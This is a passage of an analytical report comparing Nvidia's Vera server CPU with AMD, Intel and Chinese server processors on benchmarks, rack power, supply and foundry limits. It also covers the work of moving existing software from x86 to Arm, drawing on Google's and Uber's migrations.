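AMD answered the Phoronix test within two weeks in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026). It argued that the work done per rack should count because customers buy racks with a fixed supply of power. AMD estimated that a rack of its 192-core EPYC 9965 chips does 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras, and that a rack of its 256-core Venice chips would do 3.3 times as much.

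AMD had no Vera to test. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) describes how it arrived at the numbers:

1. AMD took its earlier measurements of a server with two Grace chips on six kinds of work.
2. It multiplied them by 1.63, Vera's average lead over Grace in the Phoronix test, to get figures for a server with two Veras.
3. It estimated from the chips' rated power and the other components that a two-socket EPYC 9965 server uses 1.18 times as much power as a Vera server, and a Venice server 1.41 times as much.
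4. It filled each rack up to 100 kilowatts, so that for every 100 Vera servers there are 85 servers with the EPYC 9965 or 71 with Venice.
5. It multiplied the number of servers by the speed of each.

The results, with Vera as 1, were as follows:

| Work | Xeon 6980P | EPYC 9965 | Venice, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2017, integer | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Java | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| Web serving | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
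| Redis (key-value store) | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Memcached (cache) | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| Databases | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 |
| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |

The second step is the weak one. An average over compilers, Python and file compression need not hold for a web server or a cache. Java and databases are where AMD has Vera furthest behind, yet Vera did exceptionally well in the Java and ClickHouse tests at Phoronix. Those were different programs from AMD's, but they suggest that Vera improved on Grace by more than 1.63 in some of this work. The multiplier may also be too low for busy servers in general. If some of the Phoronix tests left cores idle, they did not reward Vera for its 16 extra cores or its second thread per core. With the Bristol figure of 1.89 instead of 1.63, AMD's lead would shrink from 2.37 to 2.04. (That figure comes from scientific programs, so it isn't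 ideal either.)

The Xeon column looks odd next to the Phoronix results. AMD's model implies that a server with two Xeon 6980Ps does 1.7 times as much work as one with two Veras, but the Phoronix average that supplied the 1.63 had Vera 55% ahead of the same Xeon. Both could be true, since AMD chose programs that keep hundreds of threads busy and Phoronix mostly didn't. If so, the Phoronix average is a poor basis for predicting Vera's speed in AMD's programs.

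SPEC CPU 2026 is a better check because Nvidia has since run it on real Vera chips. The best official EPYC results, from AMD's dense chips with up to 192 cores, are above 1,200, or about 1.3 times Vera's 925. With 85 EPYC servers for every 100 Vera servers, AMD's lead per rack falls to about 1.1 times, compared with 1.6 times in AMD's model, which used the older version of the test. The 1.1 figure still somewhat overstates AMD's lead, because AMD's compiler raises the EPYC score.

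AMD's power estimate seems reasonable, or even generous to Nvidia. If an EPYC 9965 server used no more power than a Vera server, AMD's lead would grow from 2.37 times to 2.79 times. AMD's choice of workloads is also defensible, since agents rely on databases, caches and web services as well as sandboxes. But Tom's Hardware noted that these are general data center benchmarks labeled "agentic", and that networking, heat and power become limits as a system grows, which simple multiplication ignores. AMD is probably right that its 192-core chip does more total work than Vera for the same power in many ordinary server programs, but the available measurements don't support a 2.37-fold lead.

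### Venice

AMD had firmer evidence in July, after Nvidia published its SPEC scores and AMD ran the same test with the same compiler on Venice chips. Two 256-core EPYC 9996s scored 2,070, 2.2 times the score of two Veras. Two 96-core Venice chips with a high clock rate scored 1,210, or 6.3 points per core, which is 1.2 times Vera's per-core score. AMD's Ravi Kuppuswamy said the company had expected a per-core lead of about 10% and had not finished tuning, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results*.

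No single Venice chip delivers both advantages. The 256-core chip scores 4.0 points per core, about three quarters of Vera's figure. The 96-core chip gets its fast cores by using more power. AMD rates it at 600 watts, compared with 450 for Vera. The 96-core chip and Vera each score about one point per rated watt, and the 256-core chip scores nearly 1.7 times as many. Tom's Hardware could not match the 96-core chip to any model in AMD's catalog. The closest one has a limit of 500 watts, so a customer who buys it may get somewhat less speed.

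Venice also removes much of Vera's lead in memory bandwidth. AMD has announced 1.6 TB/s for it, a third more than Vera. With 256 cores, Venice has only 6.3 GB/s per core, less than half of Vera's bandwidth per core. A 96-core version with the full bandwidth would have 16.7 GB/s per core, more than Vera.

All these Venice scores come from AMD. Phoronix, Tom's Hardware and the Bristol researchers compared Vera with AMD's 2024 generation, so their results show how Vera performs against the EPYC servers that companies already own. They are a weaker guide to how it compares with the ones AMD is now bringing to market.

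### Intel's position

Intel appears not to have published a comparison with Vera. Its best argument would be total output, which AMD's model partly supports. The model estimates that a rack of Xeon 6980Ps produces 1.46 times the output of a rack of Veras, though the method's weaknesses apply here too. Intel's chips also beat Vera in some of the arithmetic-heavy programs in the Bristol study. But the Xeon 6980P was well behind Vera in the May test and used the most power of any chip in the October test.

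Intel's newer Clearwater Forest chips have up to 288 smaller cores. ServeTheHome found that they do well in SPEC's test of total output, but that their individual cores are in a slower class. It suspects that Intel has said little about its top model because the chip arrived late and doesn't beat AMD's EPYC 9965 from 2024. Diamond Rapids, Intel's next generation of fast cores, will be a closer match for Vera. Until it launches, Intel has the weakest case of the three on speed, though it has advantages in existing software and customer relationships.

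### Per core, per server or per rack

The SPEC scores show how each company can truthfully claim to lead. All of the following are for servers with two chips:

| Chip | Cores in server | Score | Score per core | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 176 | 925 | 5.3 | Nvidia |
| EPYC 9755 | 256 | 898 | 3.5 | Nvidia |
| EPYC 9755 | 256 | over 1,000 | over 3.9 | Official |
| EPYC 9965 | 384 | over 1,200 | over 3.1 | Official |
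| Venice, 96 cores | 192 | 1,210 | 6.3 | AMD |
| Venice, 256 cores | 512 | 2,070 | 4.0 | AMD |

Vera has the highest per-core speed of the chips that predate AMD's Venice, slightly ahead of the EPYC 9575F. AMD's larger chips have higher total throughput.

Comparisons per core also depend on whether testers use each core's second thread. ServeTheHome found in its own tests that using both threads adds 32 to 33% to the output of one of AMD's current cores, so a test with one thread per core leaves out about a quarter of an EPYC core's full output. Vera's second thread adds output as well, so the fairest figures come from tests that load every thread on both chips, as SPEC's rate test does.

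Results per rack depend on what the data center is short of. AMD assumes that it is power. If floor space is the limit, the outcome changes. Nvidia's liquid-cooled rack holds 256 Veras, or 128 pairs, which would total about 118,000 points at 925 per pair. AMD says a comparable rack holds more than 27,000 cores of its 2024 generation. That is about 70 servers with two EPYC 9965s, or roughly 84,000 points. Nvidia's rack would do 1.4 times as much work in the same space. With more than 36,000 Venice cores, AMD's rack would reach about 146,000 points and lead again. (These totals assume that the chips run as fast in a packed rack as in a single server.)

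Nvidia's and AMD's rack comparisons assume different power limits. A full Nvidia rack needs up to 115 kilowatts for the processors alone, so an operator with AMD's 100-kilowatt limit would have to leave some slots empty or slow the chips down. Neither limit matters much to a company that spreads a few hundred two-socket servers over an existing data center, as the Chinese customer in Reuters' June report planned to do. If its software runs on Arm, such a buyer could get about the same total performance from Vera as from AMD's 128-core EPYC, with faster individual cores.

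## Server CPUs made by Chinese firms

Chinese firms sell or rent out server CPUs with up to 128 cores, and Huawei has announced one with 192. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing any of them with Vera, but indirect evidence suggests that a Vera core is about twice as fast as the best Chinese cores that have been independently tested. Domestic CPUs have other strengths. Hygon's and Zhaoxin's run existing x86 programs, and Huawei and Hygon build theirs into complete systems with their own AI chips. The makers' main problem is supply, because most have little or no access to the most advanced foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs).

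### Huawei's Kunpeng

Kunpeng uses the Arm instruction set, as Vera does. Huawei licenses the instruction set from Arm but designs its own core, called TaiShan, instead of licensing a finished one. Newer Arm chips can generally execute older Arm instructions, so most programs compiled for Kunpeng should run on Vera unchanged. This makes it technically easy for Huawei's customers to switch to Vera, and almost as easy to switch back.

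Huawei's Kunpeng 920 dates from 2019. Early versions had up to 64 cores and modest speed per core, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress*. Huawei has since used the same name for chips with a faster core, one of which it rents out through its cloud as "kc2". The newer core is about 1.8 times as fast, but buyers can't tell from the name alone which core they are getting.

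A hardware enthusiast also took apart a Kunpeng 930 in 2025. Wccftech's *Teardown Reveals Huawei’s Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930* (2025) reported that the chip has 120 cores and 364 megabytes of level 3 cache, and that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made it on a 5-nanometer process. The teardown shows that the chip exists, but not how many Huawei has.

Huawei plans two versions of its next-generation Kunpeng 950, one with 96 cores and 192 threads and the other with 192 cores and 384 threads. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, promised to unveil both in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Huawei progetta una CPU da 256 core per sfidare AMD EPYC*. Wccftech reported a fourth-quarter launch. Both may be right if Huawei showed the chip well before selling it. In March 2026, Huawei presented the TaiShan 950, a large computer designed around the chip, at a trade fair in Barcelona.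 It is unclear whether ordinary customers can buy a Kunpeng 950 server in late 2026. Huawei expects the Kunpeng 960, with more than 256 cores, in early 2028.

### Hygon's license from AMD

Hygon can make x86 chips because of a deal with AMD. According to heise online's *Hygon C86-5G*, Hygon began as part of a joint venture between AMD and THATIC, a Chinese investment company, and AMD licensed its EPYC technology to the venture. Hygon's first chips were closely related to AMD's first EPYC generation. The US government restricted dealings with Hygon in 2019, and AMD did not license its later designs.

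The license lets Hygon's CPUs run existing x86 programs, an advantage over Vera that benchmarks don't measure. Hygon puts the number of these programs in the millions in its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). A company can usually copy a program from a Xeon server to a Hygon server and run it. One exception is a program compiled to require AVX-512, a set of instructions for processing 512 bits at once. AMD's first EPYC generation lacked AVX-512, and the program would fail on a Hygon chip that also lacks it. Most programs check whether AVX-512 is available and can run without it.

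Hygon's C86-4G generation has up to 64 cores and 128 threads, according to Fudzilla's *Hygon ditches AMD Zen to forge 128-core monster* (2025). Hygon presented its successor, the C86-5G, in June 2026. Ubergizmo (2026) lists 128 cores, 512 threads and 104 PCI Express lanes. Each core runs four threads, twice as many as on Vera. Ubergizmo also reports Hygon's claim that the new core completes over 15% more instructions per cycle. Mujtaba, an editor at Wccftech, expected production to begin between 2026 and 2027, so the C86-5G may not be on general sale yet.

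An earlier roadmap listed the C86-5G with 16 channels of DDR5 memory at 5,600 million transfers per second. That gives 717 GB/s, or 5.6 GB/s per core, less than half of Vera's 13.6 GB/s per core. The C86-5G has a higher peak arithmetic rate. Hygon puts it at 10 trillion double-precision operations per second, while Vera's 88 Olympus cores would reach about 7 trillion at 3.3 GHz with all six vector units in each core fully used. Hygon's chip therefore looks promising on paper for some scientific programs, but compilers and web servers use little of this arithmetic capacity.

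Fudzilla described the C86-5G as a complete break from AMD's designs. Outsiders can't easily verify this claim, and it matters little to buyers whose programs need only the instruction set.

### Phytium, Loongson and Zhaoxin

Phytium belongs to the state-owned group China Electronics and uses the Arm instruction set, as Chen notes in *国产CPU首次在5G扩皮基站实现规模化应用*. Its main server chip, the S5000C, has 64 cores of Phytium's own design and is sold in ordinary servers. EVOC's data sheet *EIS-2210-FT 19"2U机架工业服务器* describes a two-socket server running at 2.1 GHz, with ten memory slots at 4,000 million transfers per second. Even if every slot has its own channel, the memory bandwidth is 320 GB/s for 128 cores, or 2.5 GB/s per core. Phytium also makes an S5000C-M for 5G base stations and an S5000C-E, which China Telecom's cloud business benchmarked in 2026.

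Loongson took the most independent route. After many years of using the American MIPS instruction set, it created its own, LoongArch, which requires no foreign license. However, x86 and Arm programs need new versions or a translator to run on LoongArch, and many foreign suppliers don't offer LoongArch versions of their software.

Loongson developed its current server chip, the 3C6000, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Loongson 3C6000 Server CPU* (2025), from the academy's Institute of Computing Technology, lists 16 cores at 2.2 GHz and a 12-nanometer process. Loongson also puts two or four of these dies in one package, for up to 64 cores and 128 threads. The largest version has a power rating of 300 watts, according to Mujtaba's *Loongson Unveils China’s Next-Gen 64-Core CPUs*. That is 4.7 watts per core, close to Vera's 5.1, but Vera's cores are much faster. In June 2026 Loongson added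 the 16-core 3C3000 for small file and web servers, so few buyers will be choosing between it and Vera. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Loongson launches homegrown 16-core server CPU built on LoongArch architecture* reported a power rating of 40 watts and performance equal to the older 3C5000's.

Zhaoxin got its x86 technology from VIA, one of the few companies besides Intel and AMD with rights to the instruction set, so its chips run existing x86 programs, as Hygon's do. Cui reports in *从“好用”走向“爱用” 兆芯将推新一代服务器* that Zhaoxin now describes its x86 line as independent and has signed agreements with 11 server makers. Its newest server chip, the KH-50000, has up to 96 cores. In September 2026, Zhaoxin announced in *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评* that the chip had passed a national security assessment, which matters to government buyers.

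### Alibaba's Yitian

Alibaba designed the Yitian 710 for its own data centers. The chip has 128 Arm cores, 128 MB of L3 cache and eight memory channels with a total bandwidth of 307 GB/s, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China-Made 128-Core Arm Chip Takes Overall Performance Lead in Integer Workloads*. That is 2.4 GB/s per core, less than a fifth of Vera's per-core bandwidth. Alibaba licensed the Neoverse N2 core from Arm. It does not sell the chip, so other companies can only rent Yitian servers in Alibaba's cloud.

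Yitian makes it easier for Alibaba to adopt Vera, but it also shows that Alibaba can design a server CPU around a licensed core. The company could do so again if it found a foundry to make the chip. Huawei also uses its own CPU, Kunpeng, in its cloud. Other Chinese cloud companies have published little about server CPUs of their own.

The main chips compare as follows:

| Chip | Instruction set | Cores / threads | Memory | Process | Status in late 2026 |
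|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng 920 (2019) | Arm | 64 / 64 | DDR4 | 7 nm | In use; newer versions exist |
| Kunpeng 950 | Arm | 96 / 192 or 192 / 384 | Not stated | Not stated | Shown; general sale unclear |
| Hygon C86-4G | x86 | 64 / 128 | DDR5 | Not stated | On sale |
| Hygon C86-5G | x86 | 128 / 512 | 16 channels, DDR5 | Not stated | Presented; production due 2026–27 |
| Phytium S5000C | Arm | 64 cores | DDR5 | Not stated | On sale |
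| Loongson 3C6000 series | LoongArch | 16 / 32 to 64 / 128 | DDR4 | 12 nm | On sale |
| Zhaoxin KH-50000 | x86 | 96 cores | DDR5 | Not stated | Announced; security assessment passed |
| Yitian 710 | Arm | 128 / 128 | 8 channels, DDR5 | 5 nm | Rental only |

### Published benchmarks

Chinese chipmakers have published few results that outsiders can check. The official score for the Kunpeng 920 comes from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, which tested a Huawei TaiShan 200 server with SPEC CPU 2017 in September 2021. SPEC (2021), the consortium behind the suite, lists an integer score of 389 for the server, or about 3.0 points per core across its two 64-core chips. This score can't be compared with Vera's 925 because Nvidia used the newer SPEC CPU 2026, which has a different scale.

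In 2022 Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba's Yitian 710 had the highest official integer score of any processor. SPEC (2022) now lists the result without a score and marks its tests "NC", for non-compliant. The chip may well have been that fast, but the result is no longer valid evidence of its speed.

SPEC (2026) lists another official result, from a test by China Telecom's cloud business on servers with Phytium's S5000C-E. The servers ran 1,039 virtual machines and took 47 seconds on average to start one. The result is evidence that a large cloud can operate on Phytium chips, but it is a poor measure of CPU speed because the score also depends on the number of servers, their disks and the cloud software.

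Loongson compared the 3C6000 with Intel's Xeon Silver 4314, a mid-range chip from 2021 that also has 16 cores. The comparison makes sense for a company replacing old office servers, but both chips are far below Vera's class.

The best independent figures come from jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2017 Rate*, a page on a programmer's personal website. The programmer ran one copy of each integer test on each machine, so the results show single-core speed with the rest of the chip idle. With the same basic compiler setting throughout, AMD's EPYC 9755 scored 8.57, the Yitian 710 scored 5.79 and Huawei's newer Kunpeng scored 5.53. The best Chinese cores in the set were slightly faster than those of an EPYC from AMD's 2021 generation, which scored 5.18.

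Hygon's 7390 scored only 2.97, about 3% less than a first-generation AMD EPYC from 2017, which is consistent with its origins in technology licensed from AMD. Hygon's current chips are probably faster, since the 7390 is older than the C86-4G, which does not appear in the results. The lack of data on how much faster they are is one of the larger gaps in the evidence, because Vera is likely to compete with many Hygon servers in China.

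Phytium's server chip is also missing, but the page includes another tester's score of 4.24 for a Phytium desktop chip with the same type of core. The newer Kunpeng scored 6.00 in that series. Chips and Cheese, a website that analyzes processors, tested an older Zhaoxin laptop chip that scored 2.07, but that result is of almost no use for judging the KH-50000.

### A rough comparison with Vera

The EPYC 9755 makes an indirect comparison possible, because Nvidia measured Vera against it too:

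Vera ÷ Chinese chip = (Vera ÷ EPYC 9755) × (EPYC 9755 ÷ Chinese chip)

The second ratio comes from the scores above and is 8.57 ÷ 5.79, or 1.48, for the Yitian 710. The first ratio is less certain. ServeTheHome estimated that Vera would still win every single-thread integer test against an EPYC with a 20% higher clock rate, which means that Vera was at least 1.2 times as fast as the EPYC 9755 in each test. With all threads busy, Vera was 1.5 times as fast per core. The table uses 1.2 and 1.5 as the low and high estimates of the first ratio, although the true single-thread average could be above 1.5.

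| Chip | One-core score | EPYC 9755's lead | Vera's estimated lead per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yitian 710 | 5.79 | 1.48 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Kunpeng 920, newer core | 5.53 | 1.55 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Loongson 3C6000 | 4.19 | 2.05 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Kunpeng 920, 2019 core | 3.10 | 2.76 | 3.3 to 4.1 |
| Hygon 7390 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.5 to 4.3 |

The same method, with the newer Kunpeng as the intermediate comparison, estimates that Vera performs 2.6 to 3.3 times as well as Phytium's core. Its lead over the S5000C is probably larger, because server chips tend to run at lower clock rates than desktop chips.

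The main source of error is that the two ratios come from different suites, SPEC CPU 2017 and 2026. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Rate* allows a check, because Amazon's Graviton 5, another Arm chip, appears in both sets of results. Graviton 5 scored 1.68 times as high as the newer Kunpeng in the 2017 suite and 1.74 times as high in the 2026 suite. Its ratio to the 2019 Kunpeng was 2.9 in both. Its ratio to Loongson rose from 2.2 to 2.6, although the two tests used slightly different Loongson models. The change of suite therefore adds an error of a few percent for Kunpeng and about 20% for Loongson.

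The programmer also found that optimizing a whole program at once raised scores by about 4%, and a different memory allocator raised them by another 4 to 10%. A newer compiler made Loongson's chip 7% faster. The Yitian score is less reliable than the others because it comes from a rented machine with two virtual cores, and jia.je recommends at least four to avoid large fluctuations.

Together, these errors could shift each estimate by perhaps a quarter in either direction. A Vera core is most likely about twice as fast as the newer Kunpeng core, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to nearly 3 times as fast.

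A more direct comparison gives similar results. In the 2026 suite, Vera scored 5.3 points per core and the newer Kunpeng core scored 2.42, a ratio of 2.2. The test conditions were uneven, because each Vera core ran two threads and shared cache and memory with 87 other cores, while the Kunpeng core ran a single copy and didn't have to share. The ratio is 3.6 for the 2019 Kunpeng and 3.3 for Loongson. Both Kunpeng ratios fall within the table's ranges for those chips, and the Loongson ratio is slightly above its range.

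The speed of a whole chip also depends on its number of cores. If a Vera core equals two of Huawei's newer cores, a full Vera equals about 176 of them. A 192-core Kunpeng 950 could then match Vera's total output if Huawei can keep all the cores supplied with power and data. By the same reasoning, a Yitian 710 would have 65 to 80% of Vera's output. Vera's advantage over the newest Chinese chips may therefore be mostly shorter waiting times, as it is against AMD's large chips.

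### Foundries and yields

Most Chinese CPU companies own no factories. Hygon designs its chips and pays others to make, package and test them, and it does not name the foundry or the manufacturing process in its product descriptions. Such secrecy is common among these companies because they could lose a supplier if they attract the US government's attention.

TSMC makes AMD's server CPUs and most other advanced chips. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and similar restrictions apply to several other Chinese CPU designers. If the teardown of the Kunpeng 930 identified the process correctly, Huawei may have had the silicon made before the cutoff and stored it, or obtained it through another company, but neither source could guarantee a steady supply. Alibaba's Yitian has a related weakness because it was made with a 5-nanometer process from outside mainland China.

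The main alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry. It can't buy the newest type of lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns in one exposure, so it has to expose the same layer several times with older machines. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so a factory produces fewer wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) and fewer of the chips on them work.

The share of chips that work is the yield. A simple formula relates it to the chip's area A and the number of defects per square centimeter D:

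yield = e^(−A × D)

Suppose that a chip of 6 square centimeters comes from a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimeter. About 55% of the chips work. At 0.3 defects, only 17% do. If the designer splits the chip into four pieces of 1.5 square centimeters each, the yield in the worse factory rises to 64%, because a defect ruins only one small piece. (The defect rates are made up, and real factories can also sell some flawed chips with fewer active cores.)

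This gives Chinese designers a strong reason to use chiplets. Loongson builds its 64-core chip from four 16-core pieces, and Hygon describes a modular chiplet design in its annual report. Chiplets are only a partial solution because packaging them is difficult. Hygon claims to have improved yields significantly on several projects, but neither it nor the other makers give figures, so outside estimates of how many CPUs China can produce are mostly guesswork.

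Loongson avoids the worst of this by using a 12-nanometer process, because older processes are easier to obtain and have better yields. The drawbacks include a clock speed of only 2.2 GHz for the 3C6000, and each core needs nearly as much power as one of Vera's.

### Competition with AI chips

CPUs compete for the same factories as AI accelerators (chips built mainly for AI, whether or not they are GPUs). SMIC's net profit rose by 262% in the second quarter of 2026 and its revenue passed $3 billion, mainly because of AI demand, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). China Securities Journal (2026) reported in August that production capacity and electricity were becoming the bottleneck for new AI data centers, and that revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had more than doubled in the first half of the year.

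Huawei and Hygon each have to choose how much of their production capacity to use for CPUs and how much for accelerators. A wafer that Huawei uses for its Kunpeng CPUs can't also produce Ascend, its AI accelerator, if both need the same production line. Accelerators are more likely to get priority, because hardly any Nvidia GPUs reach China and customers have few other options, while they can still buy CPUs from Intel and AMD. But accelerators need host CPUs, so Huawei can't neglect Kunpeng altogether, though it may have fewer to sell separately.

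Hygon's accounts suggest that it is buying supplies in advance. Its inventory reached a record 7.33 billion yuan at the end of March 2026, according to the broker's report *26Q1 业绩同比稳健增长，关注今年国产算力客户放量节奏* (2026). Revenue that quarter was 68% higher than a year earlier, so weak sales probably don't explain the growth in inventory. Hygon's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026) shows that first-half revenue rose by 67% to 9.1 billion yuan, while cash flow from operations fell from 2.2 billion yuan to minus 0.4 billion. Stocking up on chips or paying suppliers early would produce figures like these. However, the figures combine CPUs and accelerators, so they don't show how many CPUs Hygon can deliver.

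Shortages of domestic CPUs would help Vera, since buyers who can't get enough Kunpeng servers have to consider other suppliers. They would also help Intel and AMD, whose chips don't require a move to Arm.

### Complete domestic systems

Chinese companies increasingly sell AI hardware as supernodes, which connect many accelerators with links fast enough for software to treat them as one machine. The accelerators exchange data directly, avoiding the delay in ordinary clusters when data moves between servers through CPUs and a network. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) quotes an industry executive who put the efficiency gain from his company's product at more than 30% and called 2026 the first year of such systems from major manufacturers.

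Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs do the general-purpose work in its AI systems. The CloudMatrix 384, for example, has 192 Kunpengs and 384 Ascend chips. The later Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend chips. Its basic unit is a cabinet with 64 of them, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, so the largest version needs 128 cabinets. Huawei's own interconnect, UnifiedBus, gives the chips a common set of memory addresses, so one chip can read data held by another without a program on the other side having to send it. Huawei also supplies CANN, the software that AI programs use to run on Ascend.

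A customer who orders such a system gets Kunpeng with it, so Nvidia has no separate CPU purchase to compete for. Replacing the CPUs with Vera later would be even harder. Vera has no UnifiedBus connection, so it would have to reach the accelerators through a slower standard connection. The accelerators would also need drivers (the programs through which an operating system controls a device) that Huawei had tested on Vera. Ascend already works with Arm CPUs, which would help, but Huawei has little reason to assist a competitor. A faster CPU would also speed up less of the work, because the accelerators in a supernode bypass the CPU when they exchange data.

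Hygon has taken a more open approach. In September 2025 it published HSL, the protocol that connects its CPUs to other chips, and invited makers of accelerators, network chips and servers to use it. HSL keeps the caches of connected chips consistent, so an accelerator doesn't keep using an old copy of data that the CPU has changed. Other Chinese accelerator companies can use it to connect their chips to Hygon CPUs through a similar kind of link to the one between Vera and Nvidia's GPUs. A company that builds HSL into its chip would lose that link if its customer switched to Vera.

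Hygon also makes its own accelerators, which it calls DCUs. The cloud company UCloud began renting out servers with these accelerators in its public cloud in August 2026, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026). Hygon's largest shareholder, with 28%, is the server and supercomputer maker Sugon, which profits both from selling Hygon servers and from Hygon's success. Hygon says its ecosystem has more than 6,000 partners, who have completed over 15,000 tests of software and hardware, though that count surely includes some trivial tests. Still, a bank that buys a tested combination of server, operating system and database can skip much of the checking it would have to do for Vera.

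Some domestic systems are open to foreign CPUs. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes Huawei's plan for an Ascend card that also fits a standard PCI Express slot in existing servers. An x86 server can hold such a card, and in principle a Vera server could too if Huawei provided the drivers.

Vera has a better chance in servers without accelerators. Agents' sandboxes don't need a fast link to the model, so they can run on Vera while the model runs on Ascend. Huawei also wants this business, and its TaiShan 950 SuperPoD links Kunpeng 950 CPUs for databases and other business programs. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* lists the TaiShan alongside the Atlas 950. The TaiShan is the closest Chinese counterpart to Nvidia's rack of 256 Veras, but there seem to be no independent results for it yet.

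## Running existing software on an Arm chip

Most server programs can move from x86 to Arm with modest changes. Google has moved tens of thousands of them. Most of the effort went into build settings and tests, and AI tools now do part of that work. Chinese companies that use servers with Kunpeng or Yitian chips, which are also Arm, have already done much of the same work. Vera is harder to adopt when the buyer doesn't have a program's source code or when a system is designed around Chinese AI chips.

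### Recompiling and replacing x86-specific code

A company starts by compiling its program for Arm, along with every library the program uses. A payroll program might use one library for encryption, another to read spreadsheets and a third to reach the database. If one of these was built only for x86, the company has to find a newer version that supports Arm, compile the library from source or replace it.

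Open-source libraries rarely cause much trouble. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17,001 packages in the Open Build Service, a public system that compiles Linux software, build on x86 and 16,892 build on Arm. A successful build is the first step in moving a program to Arm, but it doesn't prove that the program runs correctly or fast.

Some programs also contain code that only works on x86, because programmers sometimes choose the vector instructions themselves to speed up a slow routine. One of x86's AVX instructions adds eight 32-bit numbers at once, while Arm's basic vector instructions, called Neon, add four. To move the routine to Arm, a programmer has to replace each AVX addition with two Neon ones, or rewrite the routine in plain C and let the compiler choose the instructions. Such routines are common in video encoders, databases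 and numerical libraries, but rare in ordinary business programs.

Programs can also give slightly different results on Arm. Compilers for Arm often combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. For example, if a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two steps, it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0. The combined instruction gives 0.0001. A test that passes only if the answer is exactly 0 fails on Arm, even though Arm's answer is more accurate. The ride-hailing company Uber found such differences in its Go programs, according to its *Adopting Arm at Scale*.

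### A memory-ordering error

The most troublesome errors involve two cores that share data. Suppose a shop's program has two variables, price and ready, which both start at 0. One core works out the price while another waits to charge the customer:

1. Core A writes 120 to price.
2. Core A writes 1 to ready.
3. Core B keeps reading ready until it finds 1.
4. Core B reads price and charges that amount.

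Suppose core A replaces an old `price` of 0 with 120, then sets `ready` to 1. When core B sees that `ready` is 1, it reads `price` and charges the customer that amount. On an x86 chip, other cores see core A's writes in the order A made them, and core B's reads also stay in order, so the customer pays 120. Arm's rules are looser. If core A already has `ready` in its cache but must wait for `price`, the write to `ready` may become visible first. Core B then reads the old price and charges nothing.

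This might happen only once in ten million purchases and never during testing. The programmer can fix it with a small change, marking the write to ready as a "release" and the read of ready as an "acquire", so that the compiler picks Arm instructions that enforce the order. The program was also faulty on x86, because C doesn't guarantee the order of unmarked writes, but it could run there for years without failing.

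### Google's move to Arm

The best evidence on the size of the whole job comes from Google, which wanted its software to run on both x86 and its own Arm chip, Axion. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, examined 38,156 changes that Google's engineers had labeled as part of the move. An AI model sorted the changes into 16 types, so the counts for the smaller types are approximate. These are the types that concern code, tests and builds:

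| Type of change | Changes | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release settings | 32,204 | 139,611 |
| Which tests run, and with what limits | 1,303 | 13,783 |
| Content of tests | 276 | 37,052 |
| Code specific to one platform | 236 | 16,235 |
| Vector and assembly code | 74 | 4,454 |
| Data sizes and alignment | 38 | 2,574 |
| Speeding up code for Arm | 18 | 2,080 |
| Memory ordering | 12 | 49 |

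The last five rows, which cover the program code, make up only 1% of all the changes. Google's engineers had expected far more code changes. At first almost nothing in a program would build, but after a few simple fixes to shared libraries, most of it often would.

The count of 12 for memory ordering is probably too low for other companies. Google had long tested its code with tools that detect unsafe sharing between cores, and had fixed many such errors before the move began. A company that hadn't done this testing would find more of them, possibly in production.

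Google began with a few large programs, including the databases Spanner and Bigtable. A small team handled each one, with weekly meetings and careful load tests. That approach could not work for more than 100,000 programs, so Google automated the rest. One tool adds the settings for Arm, often a single line. Another moves a program to Arm servers a little at a time, compares its errors and crashes with those on x86, and moves it back to x86 if it does worse. In one group of programs, Google raised the share qualified for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6%. It reversed 1.8% of the moves in early testing and under 0.8% in the last phase.

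By October 2025, Google had moved about 30,000 programs to Arm. A December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) puts the number at roughly 60,000. These programs account for about 75% of Google's server CPU time, though some of that time is still on x86 machines.

Few companies have Google's advantages. Google keeps nearly all its source code in one place, can rebuild everything from scratch and employs the people who wrote the code. A Chinese internet company may have similar advantages, but a bank that runs software from forty suppliers does not.

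### Uber and Meta

By 2025, Uber had moved over 2,800 of its more than 5,000 services to Arm servers without a serious incident. The slowest task was replacing old software inside containers, which bundle a program with the libraries and tools it needs. Some containers relied on packages that nobody had compiled for Arm, and Uber's engineers dealt with these one by one.

Uber also started with services that were easy to move. They were all written in Go, which compiles readily for Arm, and stored no data of their own. Uber had not yet moved its Java services, databases and machine-learning jobs, so the result is good evidence for websites and apps but weaker evidence for databases.

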